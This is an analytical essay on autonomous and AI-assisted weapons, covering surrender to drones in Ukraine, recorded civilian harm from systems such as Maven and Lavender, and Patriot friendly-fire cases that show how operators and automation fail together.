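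Wood also argues that attackers with different information have different duties. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot, and the law judges each by what they could reasonably have known. This is sound law, but it is awkward to apply to small drones, which fly as high as an aircraft on the way to a target and then come as close as an infantryman.

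Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. It contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A commander can drop a bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will kill all the soldiers, and probably three to five civilians whose mops or telephones it mistakes for guns. Wood concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the commander may use the drone, and normally must, because it kills fewer civilians.

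The comparison is persuasive about the civilians if the commander's estimates are right, but less so about the soldiers. A bomb explodes once, so nobody in the building has time to surrender. A drone moves from room to room, and soldiers who hear it shooting may put their hands up before it reaches them. Wood expects it to kill them all because it recognises their uniforms. Yet he writes in a footnote that a weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy fighters would be unlawful, and that an autonomous weapon therefore needs at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless its users deploy it in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike. By that standard, the drone in his example needs software to recognise such people, which he has not given it.

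The example also depends on the building, because Wood treats the civilian deaths as incidental to an attack on a headquarters, which is a military target whoever is inside. He acknowledges that this part of his argument is controversial. His reasoning would be much harder to apply to a drone looking for 20 fighters among 1,000 people in the street, where the only targets are the people it picks out. The software would have selected each of the 49 civilians in the base-rate example as a target, rather than hitting them in an attack on a target nearby.

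Wood would probably not send the drone there. He accepts that when fighters wear no uniform, neither people nor machines can tell them from civilians unless fighting is under way. He proposes that the attacker hold fire until someone takes part in violence, for example by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. Sparrow considers a similar restriction, under which a weapon attacks only people who are firing at the time. Under both proposals, the decision to attack depends on what people are visibly doing rather than who they are, which is easier for software to judge and closer to what the law requires.

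This approach also has drawbacks. Sparrow expects enemy troops to stop shooting whenever such a weapon is near, as they are entitled to do. The weapon would still be useful for keeping them from firing, but it could not stop them from moving or digging in. The approach would also still produce false alarms. If the software mistook one civilian in 200 for someone aiming a rifle, it would mark about five of the 980 civilians in the town.

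Wood thinks the problem of telling fighters from civilians is mostly solved when both sides wear uniforms, because machines can already match clothing to an enemy's uniform. Bondar's assessment of drones in Ukraine is much less optimistic. The two may have different conditions in mind, since a uniform is easy to recognise in a clear close-up but hard to recognise under thermal foil in fog. Wood himself notes that both armies in Ukraine, short of equipment, use civilian vehicles for supplies, evacuation and even assaults.

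### Surrenders to robots and drones in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to unmanned machines many times since 2025. In the best-known cases, people were controlling the machines.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reports the brigade's account. Flying drones and robots carrying explosives hit the position, which had withstood two earlier assaults. When another robot approached the ruined dugout, the surviving Russian soldiers surrendered to avoid being blown up. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* adds that they wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Ukrainian troops saw the sign through a drone's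 camera, and drones then guided two survivors to Ukrainian lines.

A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) seems to describe the same event, but in its version the robot broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and 17 men came out. Although the accounts conflict on the number of men, both describe an operation that soldiers ran from a distance. In Militarnyi's version, people noticed the sign and understood it.

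The cardboard sign is a good test of the disagreement between Sparrow and Wood. It clearly expressed an intention to surrender, so Article 41 would protect the men who held it up, but it is not on the usual list of signs. Software can read writing in a picture, so a machine could in principle have interpreted the message. But its designers would have had to anticipate that a sentence on a box might be a reason not to fire.

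On January 27, 2026, the Ukrainian company DevDroid announced that its armed ground robot, the Droid TW-7.62, had captured three Russian soldiers near Lyman. In the company's video, the men approach the robot one at a time, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the machine "autonomous" but also mentions remote supervision. Litnarovych, writing for UNITED24 Media, describes the robot as remotely operated, and another UNITED24 Media article, citing DevDroid, reports that it guided the prisoners "under remote control". According to DevDroid, the robot's software can find, lock on to and track targets. Those functions do not include recognising surrender, which the operator appears to have done.

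The largest reported case came in autumn 2026, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive called Vivaldi. By September 28, Ukraine's Third Army Corps had announced about 250 prisoners, according to *Ukraine outfoxes Russia near Donetsk’s fortress belt with Soviet BTR-60s* (Mukhina, 2026). *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) attributes a figure of more than 250 to Kyiv and describes robots dropped behind Russian lines and armoured carriers packed with explosives. The ground robots were remote-controlled, according to *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026).

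Robots were also only part of the reason for these surrenders. The corps' chief of staff told the Ukrainian outlet NV that the Russians were surrounded and lacked food and water (*Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, 2026). Soldiers in that position often surrender to ordinary infantry.

Smaller cases have become common. UNITED24 Media reported that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian drone units in one winter. In several cases, operators watched and directed the men until ground troops could take them into custody.

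These reports come mostly from the units involved or from a manufacturer, all of which have reasons to publicise success. A soldier whose attempt to surrender failed is unlikely to appear in such a video, so the reports don't show how often drones kill people who are trying to surrender. They do show that people can surrender to an aircraft if somebody is watching through its camera and is willing to wait, so the American lawyer in the Apache case was wrong in practice as well as in law. None of the reports shows software recognising a surrender and holding fire without human help.

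### Pretending to surrender

Some soldiers pretend to surrender so they can attack or escape. This is perfidy, the war crime of betraying an enemy's trust in the protections of the law. Like other tricks, it will spread if it works on a machine. Sparrow describes soldiers who raise their hands whenever an autonomous weapon appears and start fighting again after it leaves. If the weapon recorded the trick and met the same unit a day later, the soldiers might be pretending again or might really be surrendering.

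Software that tried to detect fake surrenders could also reject more genuine surrenders than fake ones. If 20 of every 1,000 soldiers who raised their hands were pretending, and the software judged 95% of each group correctly, it would identify 19 pretenders and wrongly reject 49 genuine surrenders. A safer rule is to accept every apparent surrender until the person does something hostile.

That rule is dangerous for human soldiers. At Goose Green in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two of his men were killed when they went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. The facts are disputed, and it may not have been a trick, since one group of Argentines was apparently surrendering while another fought on. If a robot had gone forward instead, the British would have lost a robot rather than three men. An army can therefore take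 more risks in accepting a surrender with unmanned machines than with soldiers, unless the machine is protecting troops who will come under attack if the surrender is false. A weapon also has to identify which people in a trench a white flag covers, as the Goose Green case shows.

Custody is a harder problem. A soldier may sincerely surrender to a drone, then wait for hours without anyone coming to collect him. Sparrow thinks such a soldier would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. But if soldiers often did so, each side would start to suspect every surrender to a machine, which he says would be "disastrous". Ukrainian operators deal with this by keeping the drone with prisoners and leading them to Ukrainian troops. A drone that has lost its radio link can't alert anyone, and it may have only a few minutes of battery left.

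### Signals that machines can read

Another approach is to make surrender easier to recognise. Some kinds of warfare already have conspicuous signals for it. According to Sparrow, tank crews surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and getting out. Submarines surface and fly a white flag, and warships use flags and lights. He thinks software could learn these signals, and that limiting autonomous weapons to targets that use them is the most promising of the remedies he considers.

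He also includes air combat, because aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender and so a weapon has no signal to recognise. That seems hasty, since Buchan and Wood both cite the official commentary on the protocol, under which a crew can signal surrender by waggling the aircraft's wings. Wood adds that the gesture is often useless when aircraft fight beyond visual range, though a crew can still surrender by radio.

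Sparrow discusses a "surrender beacon", a small transmitter that would send an internationally agreed signal for autonomous weapons not to attack. He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles. It is less plausible that every infantry unit in the world would carry one, let alone every soldier, and militias almost certainly wouldn't. Similar transmitters could mark hospital ships, hospitals and churches, which are easier to equip because there are few of them and the people who run them generally want everyone to know where they are.

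Fighters could abuse a beacon by switching it on to escape an attack and then off again, much as they can now raise and lower their hands. They could also put stolen hospital transmitters on ammunition trucks. Cryptographic keys would make a transmitter harder to copy but wouldn't prevent the use of a stolen one. Jamming might block the signal when someone needed it. A soldier who turned on a beacon would also reveal his position to his own commanders, who might shoot deserters.

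Sparrow worries most about people without a beacon. The device would spare engineers the problem of recognising surrender only if states agreed that it was the sole way to surrender to an autonomous weapon. A soldier whose beacon had broken could then stand in the open with his hands up and still be a lawful target. States could avoid this by making the beacon optional, but weapons would then also have to hold fire for raised hands, white flags and cardboard signs, and so would need all the software that the beacon was supposed to replace.

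## What harm to civilians has been recorded?

Landmines, the simplest autonomous weapons, have the longest record of harming civilians. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey, counted at least 5,757 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of the victims whose civilian or military status was known. The public record of harm is very short for weapons that use machine learning to pick targets. It is longer for software that recommends targets to people, but armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used it.

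### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them, a small fixed-wing Molniya flying in a group of about six, killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian experts concluded that nobody was steering the drone. The drones in its group carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. The data on them was not encrypted, so the experts could examine the terrain images the drone used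 to navigate and the code for the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own but denied selling it in Russia.

People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and its software then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. On the way, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

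This was an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because software made the final choice of target. Unpredictable human behaviour did not cause the error, since the drone hit a building. A perception model that recognised every person in the street would have helped only if the drone could also have turned away in time, and no published account mentions such a function. People's behaviour affected only the consequences. Whoever sent the drone to a petrol station in a city could have foreseen that residents under attack would take cover beside walls, and that a drone falling short among buildings would probably explode near some of them.

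The evidence is good but incomplete, and it comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that no operator was in control. That the drone chose the propane tanks is an inference from the code and from how such drones work.

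Kateryna Bondar, the researcher who doubted that drones could tell soldiers from civilians, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians through fully autonomous targeting. Ukraine has been testing its own target-selecting systems in attacks in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks.

### The disputed Kargu-2 report

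The evidence from an earlier case in Libya is much weaker. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had pursued the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar there the year before. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" used in the pursuit. It wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

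The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 was operating autonomously when it attacked, and it named nobody killed by one, but many news outlets reported the episode as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, although the company had advertised autonomous operation. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller includes Libya among the places where armed forces have used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode", which leaves open whether anyone switched that mode on.

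The panel was also describing attacks on fighters and their supply convoys, so even if its strongest wording was right, the case would not be a record of civilian harm. The attacks might have involved mistakes about people who were surrendering, but nobody has published evidence either way.

### A car that human observers had missed

Most of the other cases involve decision-support software, and the best-documented system is Project Maven, the American targeting software. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

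The survivor, Barakat, said the three people in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

Maven had little autonomy here, since it only pointed out a vehicle, and the vehicle was there. If Barakat's account is right, the error was treating a car driving past a raid as a threat. The men were behaving normally, but they didn't know about the raid, so their driving looked suspicious to soldiers who did. A more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented this, though without Maven the car might have gone unnoticed.

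### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, the version of the study that Airwars published. Airwars records civilian casualties and has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The last row of the table is derived from the two rows above it.

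| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. With so few strikes, chance could explain the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5.

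Other changes could also explain both increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules requiring commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. An analyst who had helped to decide on strikes told The Intercept (2023) that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, and that the requirements were lower in Africa. Amnesty International had already blamed the looser rules for fatal misidentifications, without mentioning AI (The Intercept, 2019). US Africa Command, which runs the strikes, rejected Amnesty's findings.

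The study therefore cannot establish that Maven made strikes more dangerous to civilians. Shabibi acknowledges this, noting that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. He concludes more narrowly, and correctly, that nothing in the data supports the claim that Maven reduced harm. It is also possible that Maven made no individual strike worse but helped the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes.

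Maven's early accuracy gives some reason for concern. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. But engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software may have been more accurate there.

Asked about the study, a spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies the current Maven system, called its technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

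Official figures are much lower than those of Airwars. In April 2019 U.S. Africa Command (2019) announced that a review of its strikes since 2017 had found one that killed two civilians. They were a woman named Luul and her daughter Mariam, who was on her lap in a truck. Luul's brother drove past shortly before the strike and saw them through the window. A Pentagon inquiry concluded that the people responsible had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept. It is unknown whether Maven had any part in the strike, but a drone crew watching a truck from above has the same difficulty as software would in seeing who is inside.

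In 2025, Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). This will make later comparisons harder.

### Strikes in Iraq and Iran

In February 2024 American strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His case comes closest to an official link between Maven and a civilian's death. According to Airwars, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify the targets, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command afterwards said it "did not know". If the command that carried out a strike cannot establish what its software contributed, outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the software misidentified al-Rawi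 or the strike killed him because he was near its target.

The evidence is even weaker for the deadliest case. OECD's incident database entry *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes a mistaken attack on a school in Minab, which killed more than 175 civilians, to Maven's recommendations. An AI system wrote that summary, so it doesn't establish what Maven did. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an informed opinion about the kind of failure and doesn't establish its cause.

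### Lavender and the behaviour of people in a war

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Israel's Lavender system in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It raised the score for habits that known militants shared, such as changing phones every few months, moving house often, or being in a messaging group with a militant. At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

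People approved Lavender's targets and carried out the attacks, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, so automation bias could easily have affected their decisions.

War changes the habits that the system scored. Families who have fled their homes move repeatedly. People lose their phones or lend them to relatives, and one officer told Abraham that this made it unsafe to rely on the automatic matching of phones to people. The attacks themselves cause part of this distribution shift, since bombing makes more civilians behave in ways that were once typical of militants. Officers said the people misidentified included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had belonged to one.

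The officers said that a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. It is not publicly known how many of them the army attacked. Even if every name had been correct, most of the harm to bystanders would still have occurred because, according to the officers, people in the army had decided to allow strikes in the first weeks that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

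The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, which makes them hard to dismiss, but outsiders cannot inspect the system.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

People make the same kind of mistake without any targeting software. On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American drone crews and analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they had intelligence that an attacker might use such a car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American charity. He stopped at its office, gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water. The watchers suspected that the office was a militant safe house and mistook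 the containers for explosives. A missile then hit the car at his home, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

An inquiry by the US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new information to what one already believes. It also found that a child was visible, though easy to miss, on the video two minutes before the strike.

People, not a machine, chose Ahmadi as a target. He did nothing unusual that day, and his actions looked suspicious only to people who already suspected him. Software that correctly labelled the car, the passengers and the containers would still not have revealed what was in the containers, and software trained on the analysts' judgements would probably have reproduced them. Software might have done better than the analysts at noticing the child.

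Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, describe the strike as one of a series of attacks that American officials explained in similar ways, including the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) uses thousands of incidents to study how such errors arise. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces. The paper identifies specific human errors and then considers which of them AI could help prevent, which does not require handing over the decision to attack.

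### Heller's case for the machine

Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and does what he intends. Decades of psychological research have found that real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat. Sensors and AI are improving fast, and Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

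He adds that applying this law requires less insight into other people's intentions than critics assume. He also rejects the complaint that a machine should not decide to kill, because he thinks the people who set its targeting rules have made that decision.

Much of the detailed evidence is in *Beyond the Ban*, an article by Heller and the political scientist and lawyer Lena Trabucco. They report that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. They describe gunners who identify unknown vehicles as hostile because they expect to see the enemy. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too.

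Trabucco and Heller give the example of a group of women cutting grass with sickles where enemy fighters have recently attacked. To leave them alone, a soldier or a machine must recognise that the women are wearing ordinary clothes with no military sign, are cutting grass and not digging trenches, and are holding sickles and not rifles. A tired soldier who expects an ambush could get any of this wrong. Trabucco and Heller also cite the roboticist Ron Arkin, who argues that a robot does not need to protect itself and can therefore wait for more information before it shoots.

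### Objections to the comparison

Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, doubts that machines can make such judgements. He argues that sensors can identify a human but little more, that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could code, and that common-sense reasoning may be too hard to compute. Progress in AI has weakened the first and third objections, but the lack of a usable definition remains a problem. A large modern model would probably recognise women cutting grass in a clear picture, although a small drone's computer might not be able to run it.

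The figures on human error are also weaker evidence of human unreliability than they seem. Friendly fire may account for a high share of losses only because the enemy destroyed very little. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many times American crews saw a friendly vehicle and correctly held their fire. Trabucco and Heller also attribute nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war to human misidentification. That figure presumably covers only casualties caused by American or allied forces, since the United Nations attributed most civilian casualties to insurgents.

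Fear, noise and exhaustion mainly affect soldiers in danger, but an autonomous armed drone often replaces a remote pilot, not an infantryman. The people watching Ahmadi's car were in no danger from him and had hours to think, yet they still wrongly judged him a threat. This supports Heller's point about bias and weakens Arkin's argument, because being safe did not make the watchers cautious enough.

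Heller's reply about who decides raises a problem for his forecast. If people decide by setting a machine's targeting rules, their misjudgements remain in those rules. In Zaporizhzhia people chose a petrol station as a target, and in Gaza, according to the officers, people chose how many bystanders a strike could kill. Better recognition would not have corrected either choice.

The objection Heller himself finds most persuasive is that machines could make war easier to start, by sparing soldiers' lives and perhaps civilians' lives too. They can also make an army more willing to carry out strikes during a war. If a machine halves the civilians killed per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 50%. The Somalia figures show how much the number of strikes can matter.

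### What a fair comparison would need

Trabucco and Heller leave the question open. They propose that researchers list the mental tasks each legal rule requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, estimate how far each could improve, and then identify the situations in which each does better. This is a sensible plan, and it does not assume that either is better in every situation. In the base-rate example, the same software gave very different results in a town and in a trench, and human accuracy surely varies too.

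To compare people with machines, researchers would have to show both the same scenes with the same information. The scenes would need to include frightened civilians and fighters trying to deceive the observer, as well as people behaving as they do in training footage. Researchers would need to count wrongly attacked civilians and missed fighters separately, because a weapon that never fires would never attack a civilian but would miss every fighter. They should also test a person working with the software, because that is how armies mostly use it.

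Comparing real strikes with and without AI would take far more cases than Airwars has for Somalia. If civilians were harmed in 20% of strikes without AI and 15% of strikes with it, researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also need to know which strikes used AI, what it recommended and whether anyone overruled it, and they would have to account for differences in targets and rules of engagement.

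Somebody would then have to find out whom each strike killed. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the Kabul strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted its mistake only after reporters had visited the house and spoken to the family. An army that relied only on its own video to count errors would have recorded that strike as a success. A drone flying without a radio link may not send back any video to check.

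## How do operators and friendly troops affect reliability?

Armies mostly use targeting software with a human operator, so the software's error rate alone doesn't show how often the two together will get an attack right. The operator may correct the software's mistakes, but may also accept them or overrule the software when it is right. Other friendly troops also affect reliability, because they fly, drive and walk through the area where the weapon is searching for enemies.

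Let r be the share of cases that the machine judges correctly, c the share of its mistakes that the operator corrects, and w the share of its correct judgements that the operator wrongly overrules. Machine and operator together are then right in this share of cases:

r · (1 − w) + (1 − r) · c

Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time. An operator who corrects half of its mistakes adds 2.5 percentage points. If the same operator also overrules one in 20 of its correct judgements, that takes away 4.75 points, and the pair is right 92.75% of the time, less often than the machine alone. If the machine is right 99% of the time, an operator who corrects half of its mistakes helps only if they overrule fewer than about one in 200 of its correct judgements.

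The formula counts all mistakes equally, although a commander would consider some worse than others. An operator who lowers the overall score may still be worth having if they prevent attacks on civilians or friendly aircraft and the mistakes they add are missed shots at an empty truck.

### A Tornado coming in to land

The best-documented failures of a machine and its crew involve Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

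The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them when it began its descent.

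The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, and their missile killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator instantly.

Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States. It could therefore reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had no wider picture of which aircraft were in the air.

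The Tornado's crew were following the published speed and height for a return to that base, so anyone who had the procedures could have predicted the descent. But the people who wrote the procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were, and the people who set the missile criteria had not allowed for a friendly jet coming in to land.

The inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. It is unclear how long they could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of the system's human side, says they had less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery, but ten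 seconds would not have been. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed their rules and had not been negligent.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each shot, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody made a launcher ready again. On April 2 a Patriot unit working this way shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

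There are two accounts of how the jet was shot down. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet, also took it for a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

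In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account. He writes that radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

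Hawley's version is a clear case of mode confusion, in which an operator gives an order that would be safe in one mode but is deadly in the machine's current mode. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The ambiguity came from the standby step, which commanders had added because they no longer fully trusted the machine.

In Central Command's account, the crews treated three reports as three separate pieces of evidence. But batteries with the same kind of radar and the same software can fail in the same way, as identical drones can, so a second report may add very little evidence.

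The accounts also conflict on blame. Central Command announced that nobody would face disciplinary action, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Why nearly one shot in five hit a friend

Two of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at during the invasion were friendly aircraft. Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had certainly or probably stopped every one.

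Both judgements are fair, because there were far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units on the ground, the board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. A tiny error rate per observation was therefore enough to make nearly a fifth of the shots wrong. Similarly, most of the people marked as fighters in a town can be civilians if civilians greatly outnumber fighters there.

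The board named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot and the other air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be no friendly jets to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised leaving that mode off, but it came to rely on the mode after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors (a high c in the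 formula), and nobody tested whether they could.

After 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills Patriot officers needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Hawley warned about much of this in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But he wrote the paper before the shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about control and training.

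Switching off automatic modes would not end friendly fire, because people make the same mistake with much less automation. In the 2003 war, an American aircrew also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes their loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to Iranian drones may have fired the missiles. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 crashed after another American aircraft fired on it. The F-16's pilot ejected.

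### Watching, and taking over in time

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study after the shootdowns, described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had the same difficulty, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from anyone.

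Operators who only monitor a machine also lose track of the situation. An operator who has been identifying aircraft all night already knows roughly where each one is, while one who has been watching a computer do it has to work that out after the alarm sounds. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who only monitor notice problems later and take longer to act on them. Over months, they may also lose the basic skills they would need to intervene.

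Scharre divides the delay before a supervisor can correct a machine into the time a signal takes to travel and the time the person needs to understand the problem and decide what to do. If the total is 15 seconds and the weapon fires after 10, the supervisor cannot intervene in time. Hawley writes that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

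Smaller crews have less attention to spare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. This leaves far fewer people to notice when something looks odd.

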